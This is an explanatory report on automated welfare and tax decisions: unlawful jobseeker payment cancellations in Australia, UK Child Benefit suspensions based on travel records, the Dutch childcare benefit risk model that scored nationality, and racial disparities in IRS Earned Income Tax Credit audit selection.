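DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in February 2025 that it never intended to change how the system worked, and that the amendment was supposed to bring the Act closer to existing practice. The explanatory memorandum supports this account, since it stated the same intention. The practice was also sensible, because Services Australia restored the payment immediately when a person produced a good excuse shortly after a cancellation. The change was a small part of a large bill that officials prepared in a hurry. The Ombudsman describes people who relied on assumptions about what others knew, whereas in Robodebt officials had misled colleagues and the Ombudsman.

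The explanation accounts for the mistake but does not make the cancellations lawful. Parliament enacted a broad discretion, regardless of what DEWR had wanted, and the memorandum itself referred to not imposing inappropriate penalties.

DEWR's policy team knew that cancellations were automatic and believed the lawyers knew it too. The legal team believed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. As a result, nobody considered how the amendment would legally affect automatic cancellations. DEWR later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

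Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when its staff read a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must", and wrote that a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that the bill was meant to support existing processes, but didn't explain what removing "must" would do. It also said that no consequences for Services Australia had been identified. The Ombudsman could find no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself of this.

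### Checks that compared the software with itself

Both agencies had quality checks, and all of them missed the error for the same reason. Before each release, DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written specification of what it should do. The Ombudsman saw nothing to show that these tests also compared the software with the Act. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions the legislation did not support, but they also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

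Deloitte reached a similar conclusion from the technical side, finding that the system reliably carried out its programmed logic but that this logic did not match the law. Two of the three incidents that DEWR had called IT defects were design flaws dating from 2018, when the developers translated the policy badly. DEWR introduced the third while repairing an earlier one. The three incidents were separate from the missing discretion and together affected at least 1,326 people.

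The Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to test a system against the legislation every time they modify it, and to keep monitoring its decisions for as long as they use it. Testing after each modification would not have helped in 2022, because Parliament had changed the law but nobody had modified the system. An agency that wants to catch this kind of error has to test the system again whenever the law changes.

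Deloitte's review had quality problems. In an October 2025 letter, Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR for not following appropriate review and oversight procedures for the full report. Region, a local news site, reported that a corrected version removed more than a dozen errors, and DEWR posted further corrections in February 2026. Deloitte maintains that its corrections to the shorter statement left the findings unchanged. The agencies' own evidence also supports the finding about the missing discretion, since both told the Ombudsman that they had changed neither their procedures nor the automated system.

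### From the first warning to the pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on July 4. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them at the first warning, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. By waiting, DEWR left jobseekers at risk of losing their income through cancellations that might be unlawful.

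DEWR made no public announcement in July and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could end their payment.

In September 2024, DEWR also paused a second type of cancellation, which applies to people with suspended payments who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The system then cancelled 45 people's payments anyway. Deloitte reports that DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. These 45 are additional to the 964 and fall under a different section of the Act.

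Parliament had tried to guard against such failures. The 2022 law that created the discretion also required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on fair hearings, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted the framework in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission to fit it with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have issued the rules and amended them later. After more than three years, the Secretary still had not issued them.

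### The human decisions before the last one

In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the decisions that put people at risk of cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27 percent of them after an official talked to the jobseeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, at 21 percent each. Some people had gone on the wrong day or to the wrong place.

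Capability assessments changed even more outcomes. Services Australia carried out 3,820 of them between July and September 2024 and found that 51 percent of the people assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In about 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. A program working from the existing file would not have had that information, even if its designers had coded the law correctly.

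These figures are good evidence for having somebody talk to the jobseeker, but weaker evidence for human judgement in general, because people at the providers had made the decisions that Services Australia overturned. DEWR reviewed provider interviews in early 2024 and found that in 54 percent the provider had not properly updated the requirements of a jobseeker who could not meet them. In the examples the Ombudsman reviewed, the result of the official's conversation with jobseekers depended most on how well they could speak up for themselves and whether they would confide in a stranger. Jobseekers could not appeal against the outcome of a capability assessment.

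An official's finding could also come too late to prevent harm. In the Green and Warning Zones, people had five business days to explain a failure or get back in touch before their payment stopped. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended the payment as soon as the provider reported a failure, before Services Australia had investigated. If every reported failure led to a suspension, about 4,900 suspensions were for failures that Services Australia later rejected, based on the 27 percent rejection rate. The Ombudsman recommended that people in the Penalty Zone ideally have the same five days.

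Suspensions affected far more people than penalties did. In the 2023–24 financial year, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 jobseekers, of whom 6,895 received a financial penalty.

### Asking the missing question afterwards

DEWR decided to compensate only those of the 964 people who would have kept their benefit if an official had used the discretion lawfully, so it had to consider how the discretion applied to them, which no one had done before. Using the department's own records, its reviewers recommended compensation for 603 people. They invited the other 361 to send more information, and 54 did. By December 1, 2025, compensation totaled A$936,125 for 651 people, an average of A$1,438, or roughly four weeks' benefit.

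By DEWR's own test, about two thirds of those affected should be compensated. This is a rough estimate of how much the missing decision mattered, but the best available. The reviewers were reconstructing choices from files up to three years old, and where a file had too little information, they recommended no payment unless more evidence was found.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the procedure unfair because it made people find old information to correct a government error. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

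### The restart in late 2026

The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful were still paused in late 2026. In August, DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would stay paused until safeguards were in place, including human involvement in key decisions. He expected this in the first quarter of 2027. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers.

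DEWR restarted part of the system on October 26, 2026. It again cancels the payments of people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks, and suspends the payments of people who refuse work. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) puts these cancellations at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. There were about 440 a year of the kind that now waits for a human decision-maker.

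It is disputed whether a person considers each of the resumed cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says they happen without human oversight. Duggan promised system testing and better guidance for decision-makers, but his commitment to more human involvement concerned the provisions that remain paused. The test of whether someone got in touch within the four weeks looks close to a fixed rule, but a person with a valid reason can also keep the payment. As in Robodebt, a person who never saw the notice looks the same as one who ignored it.

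The software had made mistakes even with the fixed part of this rule. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it counted the 28 days from the wrong notice, which left people two days short. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's second report acknowledged concerns about these cancellations but did not investigate them. DEWR planned to invite people to claim compensation, in batches, from October 2026. In September it had consulted the public on the Digital Protections Framework, which was still a draft when the cancellations resumed.

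## Child Benefit suspensions in the United Kingdom: acting before anyone checks

Between August and October 2025, the British tax office stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. It asked them for evidence that they still lived in the country only after stopping the payments, much as Australian jobseekers in the Penalty Zone lost their payments before anyone had investigated the failures reported against them. The tax office later accepted that about six in ten of the Child Benefit claimants were still entitled to the money.

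HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the rate is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Entitlement normally ends after eight weeks abroad, but HMRC relies on claimants to report that they have left. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments to someone who has emigrated can continue for years. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending on the benefit.

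### What the travel records contain

HMRC sends claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compares them with passenger records and returns a list of claimants who appear to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving. The Home Office relies mainly on Advance Passenger Information, which airlines and other carriers submit before departure, so the records include people who booked a trip but never boarded. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who stayed behind because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal. Each had a recorded departure although she never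 left, and so had no recorded return.

Families who did travel could also wrongly appear to have stayed abroad, because the Home Office at first used only flight records. Those records did not show the return of a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and drive across the land border, which also produces no UK arrival record.

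The Home Office had told HMRC that the records could not establish where someone lived, but HMRC started each enquiry by stopping the payment. HMRC accepted that the records had this limit. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, one of HMRC's directors general, told MPs in January 2026 that the data "should only be the start of an enquiry".

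### The pilot and its payroll check

HMRC has run the exercise in three versions.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights, previous 12 months | Flights, previous five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | Moved to the end; simpler version brought forward in late October | Before the enquiry |
| Payment stops | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
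| Enquiries | 3,656 in ten months | 23,794 in three months | 50 a week at first |

For the pilot, HMRC randomly sampled 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff then looked for each person in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages. Someone who kept drawing a British wage during or after the supposed absence had probably not emigrated. Staff had to use judgement, because pay can have gaps, a pension can look like a wage, and a company director may be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The check removed 527 people, 12 percent of the matches. It could not help self-employed people, because PAYE does not cover them.

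HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and suspended every payment immediately. It eventually found 2,245 of these claimants ineligible. The other 1,411, nearly four in ten, were entitled to the money HMRC had stopped. The pilot already had the fault that caused the trouble in 2025, but it affected too few people to attract much attention. HMRC treated the result as a success because its other Child Benefit enquiries found only 50 percent of claims to be wrong.

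### How the rollout lost the check

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced people from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. In May 2025, a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy officials decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it from the beginning of the enquiry to the end. There, the check could help to restore a family's payment but could no longer prevent its suspension.

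No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed how the move would affect claimants. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later told MPs that it had dropped the cross-checks to "streamline the process", as the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported. The National Audit Office heard that the main reason for dropping them was staffing.

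A cross-government board that oversees data sharing might have objected to the change, but HMRC didn't tell it. In June, a month after the workshop, HMRC asked the board to approve a wider rollout based on the pilot's results. By then HMRC had already decided to change the process that produced those results, but the board relied on them and agreed. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter, and no rule required it to report changes made after the pilot, though the board has said it would expect to hear about major ones.

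In another change, this one accidental, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence from before the child's birth.

HMRC also replaced the pilot's 14 questions with 73 for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It wanted more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the longer form to all these travellers, whatever their nationality. Claimants in the rollout also had to send four pieces of evidence: return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. HMRC had not tested the longer form, which it believes most people in the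 rollout received.

The pilot could have revealed the problem with Dublin if somebody had separated its results by region. Athow suggested that it had been too small, since it had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases. But in the rollout HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and found 744 of the claimants, or 90 percent, eligible. If the proportion in the pilot was anywhere near as high, more than 100 of the 140 were false alarms, which is enough to notice. The PAYE check would not have solved the problem by itself. When HMRC later applied it to 346 Northern Irish cases, it restored only 134 payments, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*.

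### Scaling up before the results came in

HMRC began cautiously, opening about 200 to 430 enquiries a week until mid-September, and then increased the number every week. It started deciding the cases only in October, according to a letter to MPs from Marks (2026). By September 28 it had opened almost 6,000 enquiries and suspended as many payments, without results from the rollout to show how many of these people had really left the UK.

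HMRC's routine monitoring was little help because HMRC counted ineligible claims and money saved but did not directly measure what happened to claimants. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The first clear signal was a rise in calls from people under enquiry, from 132 in the week of September 15 to 1,486 in the week of October 6.

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of October 20, its busiest. Nearly a quarter of all the suspensions date from that week and the next, when HMRC stopped opening new cases.

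The repairs were fairly quick. HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simplified PAYE check, which had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. The quick training undermines the original reason for postponing the check. The full version may have been too difficult for new staff, but they could do the simplified one after a little training, and HMRC could have used it before suspending payments.

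An AI agent could perhaps do the fuller check by reading pay records and allowing for a few known complications. If HMRC used the agent only to remove people from the list, a mistaken removal would mean a missed case, but no eligible family would lose income because of it. Failing to remove someone would matter much more if HMRC then suspended payments automatically.

### What the percentages measure

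HMRC and the National Audit Office both count 2,245 ineligible claims in the pilot but calculate different rates. HMRC divides by the 3,656 enquiries it opened and gets 61 percent. The National Audit Office adds the 527 people whom the PAYE check removed, divides by 4,183, and gets 54 percent. It includes them because the rollout's 23,794 enquiries included people whom the check would have removed beforehand.

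The rollout did worse when measured on that base. By April 2026 HMRC had found 9,010 people ineligible, or 38 percent. It had confirmed 8,829 as eligible and removed another 5,327 through the PAYE check, a total of 14,156, or 59 percent. The remaining 3 percent were undecided.

The missing check does not directly explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both percentages include the people whom the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, which made eligibility easier to establish. It also says the simplified PAYE check was less strict than the original. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that HMRC restored some payments to people who had left. The five-year search may also have contributed, by bringing in more people who had been away and come back.

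What the missing check did do was expose more eligible people to suspension. It accounts for the 5,327 whose payments HMRC stopped and then restored on the evidence of their pay. The 8,829 others would have lost their payments even if HMRC had run the simplified check first. Most of the wrongful suspensions therefore came from the decision to stop the money before hearing from the claimant, which HMRC had carried over from the pilot. (The National Audit Office's press summary mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning, a figure that apparently leaves out the 5,327.)

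The 38 percent includes some people whom HMRC found ineligible because they did not reply, as in Michigan and Robodebt. HMRC ended their payments without proof that they had emigrated. In January 2026 about 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. The number found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February.

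This order of events made the early figures misleading. People who still lived in the UK had good reason to answer quickly, so HMRC found only 8 percent of the cases it closed by the end of December to be ineligible. Marks told MPs in January that HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments, 71 percent of the total. HMRC corrected its figures in March, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), and now says the number confirmed as eligible by the end of December was 12,800. HMRC's own forecast was also wide of the results. In mid-November it still expected about 64 percent of the cases to be ineligible, according to an internal report obtained by The Detail.

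HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. It had assumed it would save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims, but it found about 9,500. Both figures work out at around £6,300 per ineligible claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer of them. Because £6,300 is more than four years of Child Benefit for one child, the estimate must count payments over several years. Even at £60 million, the exercise looks worthwhile for the Treasury. The objection is to how HMRC treated eligible families, and it could have made most of the saving without suspending their payments.

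### Whether a person decided to stop the payments

Marks told MPs in a November 2025 letter that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement" (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee*, 2025). HMRC also told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the opening of enquiries or the suspensions. It said staff had to act in each case, following guidance and considering other circumstances, such as a claimant's request for more time.

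The statement about entitlement may well be accurate, since staff did read the evidence that claimants sent and nobody has shown that a program made the final decisions. But it doesn't cover the suspensions, which did most of the harm. A family loses the income as soon as the payment stops, and in the rollout this happened at least a month before HMRC would decide on entitlement.

A member of staff carried out each suspension but had little to decide. HMRC's process was to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and it did so in all 23,794 cases. If staff had been weighing individual circumstances, some payments would presumably have continued. A request for more time could not have affected the initial suspension, because claimants learned of the enquiry from the letter announcing it. The PAYE check had been the main point at which a person assessed a match before the money stopped,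 and HMRC had moved it.

Under the regulations summarised in *CBTM13010*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, HMRC "may" suspend Child Benefit, in whole or in part, where an issue arises about entitlement. A travel match probably meets that low threshold. But because the power is discretionary, an official can also keep paying while asking questions, or suspend only part of the payment. HMRC told the auditors that it usually suspended payments immediately in similar small exercises. It had made a discretionary power a standard step, and then applied it to a much larger group.

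Officials could treat suspension as a procedural step because it was an interim measure. It required no finding that the claimant had left, and HMRC would pay the arrears if the claimant proved eligible. In its equality assessment, written before the rollout, HMRC recognised that eligible claimants would have their payments suspended, but described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden". Besides protecting public funds, HMRC was using the loss of income to get claimants to reply. According to the internal report that The Detail obtained, stopping the money first would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

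A family with two children goes without about £270 during a six-week suspension, at the 2026–27 rate. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long people waited on average. It had settled 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. Some told reporters about the sudden loss of income and the distress of having to prove where they lived. Backdated payments later replaced the missing benefit, but families had still gone weeks without the money.

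By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible claimants received any. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that claimants' experience was better than the publicity suggested, but it is weak evidence for that. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and HMRC links compensation to complaints, so the total leaves out people who waited for their arrears without complaining.

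Giving claimants a month to answer before suspending their payments would have cost HMRC a modest amount. If each of the roughly 9,300 people finally found ineligible had two children and received one extra month of benefit, HMRC would have lost at most about £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the estimated savings. More than 14,000 eligible claimants would have had that month to answer while still being paid. There is still a reasonable argument for suspending first, because if most of the people on a list have emigrated, each week of delay sends public money to people who are not entitled to it, and HMRC may struggle to recover it from abroad.

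### The restart and the September 2026 update

HMRC adopted that arrangement when it restarted in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before it suspends their payments. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and gives them another month before deciding whether they are entitled to them. A suspension can still prompt a reply, but people who answer the first letter in time need not lose any income.

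HMRC has put the PAYE check back at the start of the process. It also excludes from its enquiries Northern Irish claimants whose trip was to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It now asks for two standard items of evidence instead of four, and sends the long questionnaire only to people whose first answers suggest they may need it. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week in the second half of April, while a separate team checked the handling of every case.

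The National Audit Office's report that June recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot staff an exercise as planned, and that it monitor claimants' experience as well as compliance. Marks replied on September 2 that he agreed errors had been made and would implement all the recommendations. In his update, he gave the final count for the 2025 rollout as about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 (39 percent) ineligible, with around 100 cases still open. The number found ineligible had fallen by 300 since February, partly because some claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

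By July 27 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process, more than twice as many as it would have opened at 100 a week, but had closed only about 650. Nearly half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible, which Marks compared with 39 percent in the first rollout. This apparent improvement is mostly due to HMRC now removing people with British wages before counting enquiries, whereas the first rollout counted them. Without the 5,327 people cleared by the PAYE check, the first rollout's rate would also have been about 49 percent. The better evidence for the new process is that HMRC now questions claimants before suspending their payments.

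Because of the slower pace, Marks expected the savings to fall short of the £350 million over five years that the government had forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office were discussing a longer search period for the travel records. Marks promised safeguards this time, including one to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began.

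## Dutch childcare benefits and American tax audits: who gets flagged

HMRC's false alarms fell heavily on families in Northern Ireland because of the routes people there take home. The Dutch and American tax authorities used scoring models to pick which claims to check, and they also examined some groups more than others. The Dutch model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The American model had no information about race, but it selected Black taxpayers far more often than others. Both authorities often withheld people's money during the checks, before anyone had found a fault.

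### A risk score for childcare claims

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance, often before checking the claim, and recovers any excess later. This makes fraud easy. After the Dutch press reported in 2013 that a gang had brought Bulgarians into the country to register and claim other benefits, parliament demanded stricter checks.

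That year the office introduced a risk classification model. The Dutch data protection authority later investigated it and described its workings in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from correct and incorrect claims and scored each new one between 0 and 1 on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month staff received the 100 claims with the highest scores. (The office also described the selection as every claim above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that.)

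The office reasonably wanted to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. But parents whose claims scored high could wait longer for their money. The office usually asked them for documents and could withhold the new amount until an official approved the claim, after which it paid what it owed.

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this indicator in the model's records from March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used it since 2013. The director of the benefits office told investigators that being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

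Nationality has some bearing on the benefit because foreign parents must live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It gave the same extra risk to a Polish nurse living there lawfully as to someone with no right to stay. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* calls the result racial profiling. The office had already removed the indicator because nationality no longer helped to predict errors when it retrained the model.

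### What reviewers knew about a flag

The model passed high-scoring claims to an official, who looked at the data the parent had entered or contacted the parent, and then decided. The model never refused a claim itself. Amnesty International (2021) calls such systems semi-automated because a person takes part in the decision.

The official reviewing a flagged claim could see the applicant's nationality in the processing system, but not which indicators had produced the score. Withholding the indicators may stop a reviewer from concentrating on one of them, such as a long journey to the nursery, and missing something else. But officials still knew that the claim had scored high, so they had a reason for suspicion and nothing specific to check. Had they known that the journey raised the score, a phone call might have settled the matter. They also had no way to notice whether nationality had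 pushed a claim above the threshold, so they could not discount it.

Parents were in a worse position still. Amnesty found that those whom the model had discriminated against had no effective remedy, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported.

### The all-or-nothing repayment rule

An official who found a fault had little choice about what to do next. The 2005 law on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, and the office read it as requiring parents who failed to meet a condition to repay everything.

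Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers €9,000, and she must pay the other €1,000. If she pays €200 too little, under this reading she must repay the full €9,000. A missing signature or an undeclared change in income could have the same effect. About 8,000 parents got into trouble over small mistakes like these.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, supported the tax authority's reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could consider case by case whether a demand was proportionate. Australia's software for jobseeker penalties had left out a discretion that Parliament created, whereas in the Dutch case officials and judges had themselves treated a discretionary decision as a rule-bound one. Sending a claim to a person therefore gave the parent little protection. A sympathetic official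 could see that €9,000 was an absurd amount to demand over a €200 shortfall and still believe that the law required it.

Debtors could normally pay what they could afford for two years, after which the authority treated the rest as irrecoverable, but it denied this arrangement to parents whom it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, though it is unclear whether staff did so. The €200 shortfall would have produced a debt well above that threshold. The proposed test treated a large debt as a sign of intent, even though the repayment rule had inflated the debt.

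A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the childcare benefits affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. By an early estimate, the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has since recognised well over 26,000. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax authority's use of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

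The dispute over selection continues. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, discusses press reports that the data protection regulator considers more than 50 of the tax authority's current algorithms illegal. The tax authority calls that exaggerated because the regulator expressed serious doubts in its letter but did not issue a ruling.

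### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The American case concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports people in low- and moderate-paid work. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the IRS pays out the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. To claim a child, the taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. The IRS chooses most EITC audits with the Dependent Database, a program that applies rules and risk scores to tax returns, birth records and custody records, and no examiner reviews the selection.

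*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

The calculation starts with the Black share of the population, about 12 percent, or odds of 0.136 to 1. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. Multiplying 0.136 by 4, 2 and 3 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77 percent. This assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers tested the estimates on 2.5 million taxpayers matched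 to North Carolina voter records, where people state their own race. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer above as 77 percent of a Black taxpayer and 23 percent of a non-Black one, and averages the audits in each group. This mixes the groups, so it understates the gap. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 100 percent. It overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things like income that affect audits among people of the same race. They confirmed the direction of both errors with the voter records, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

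The first method gives an IRS audit rate of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second method gives a ratio of 4.7. The researchers found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

In the researchers' main breakdown, about a fifth of the racial gap in audits arises because the IRS audits EITC claimants heavily and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Around 70 percent comes from differences among the claimants themselves, although this share varies with the method of calculation. Fortune (2024) reported that Black people made 21 percent of EITC claims and received 43 percent of the audits concerning the credit. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed children.

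### Credit errors or unpaid tax: what the model looks for

The software had no access to taxpayers' race, so the researchers looked for other causes of the gap. Ordinary audit records show errors only on returns the IRS chose to examine, so the researchers instead used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. The IRS carries out these audits for research and checks nearly every line of each return. With this data, the researchers could simulate different selection methods and see whom each would have picked.

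The IRS uses the Dependent Database to find credits that people should not have received. It could instead look for all unpaid tax, whether the error concerns a child or business income. The table shows how this choice changes the audit rates if the IRS audits 1.45 percent of EITC claimants in every case. The "perfect" rows assume that the IRS already knows the size of every error, and the "predicted" rows use a model trained on the random audits.

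| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest credit errors, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest credit errors, perfect | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax, perfect | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting audits to find credit errors roughly reproduces the actual gap in audit rates, while selecting them to find unpaid tax reverses it, even with largely the same data and the same number of audits.

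Audits that target incorrect credit claims select different people from audits that target the largest amounts of unpaid tax. An estimated 27 percent of Black claimants claim a child who does not meet the rules, compared with 16 percent of other claimants. The researchers suggest that family structure is part of the reason. For example, an unmarried man who lives with his partner and supports her child cannot claim that child. A credit error is limited to the size of the credit, while hidden income has no limit, so the largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black.

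In an earlier version of the study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) also attributed the racial gap in audit rates to the IRS's wish to avoid audits that find nothing, which favours returns likely to contain any error over returns with large ones. The later version no longer supports this explanation, and the gap depended instead on which errors the models counted. When the researchers trained models to predict the chance of an error of at least $100 instead of its amount, the gap narrowed for credit errors but widened for unpaid tax.

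Choosing the target is therefore a decision about fairness, although it can look like a technical setting. The law does not require the IRS to put credit errors first. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 political deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. An AI agent told to find the returns most likely to be wrong would also have to decide which errors to put first, and its managers might not realise they had left that decision to it.

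Cost is the best argument for the existing target. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In the researchers' simulations, returns with substantial business income made up 3 percent of the audits when the model targeted credit errors and 93 percent when it targeted unpaid tax. Switching to unpaid tax would therefore make EITC audits almost ten times as expensive. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost. But an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to audit fewer people if it switched at once.

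### Whether more flags reflect more errors

Both authorities could argue that a group with more errors should expect more checks, and for the EITC this is partly right, since Black claimants do make more of the errors that the Dependent Database looks for. Based on the table, a perfect search for credit errors would produce a gap in audit rates of 1.08 percentage points between Black and other claimants, while the actual gap was 1.96 points. By this rough estimate, differences in credit errors would explain a little over half of the gap, and only if credit errors are the right thing to look for.

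Part of the remainder seems to come from prediction errors that affect Black taxpayers more. Among claimants whom a perfect search would have left alone, the researchers' own model for credit errors selected 2.2 percent of Black claimants and 0.9 percent of others. The IRS's risk measure for wrongly claimed children was also less accurate for Black taxpayers, and its errors raised their audit rate. Incomplete birth records are a likely cause. The father's details were missing for 54 percent of the children listed by Black EITC claimants and 37 percent of those listed by others. When the record omits a father who is entitled to claim his child, the IRS cannot use it to tell him apart from a man claiming someone else's child.

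An agency's own audit results can also make a group look less honest than it is. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS judges how well it selects audits by the share that bring in no additional revenue, and that it counts an audit as successful when the taxpayer fails to reply. IRS officials said their research showed that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep choosing people who are unlikely to reply, whether or not they owe anything. Michigan and Robodebt treated silence as proof of a debt in individual cases, while at the IRS it could influence who comes under suspicion in later years.

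The defence is weaker in the Netherlands. If foreign applicants did make more mistakes for a time, some may have been about residence, which the office could have checked directly instead of raising every foreign applicant's score.

### What an audit costs someone who made no mistake

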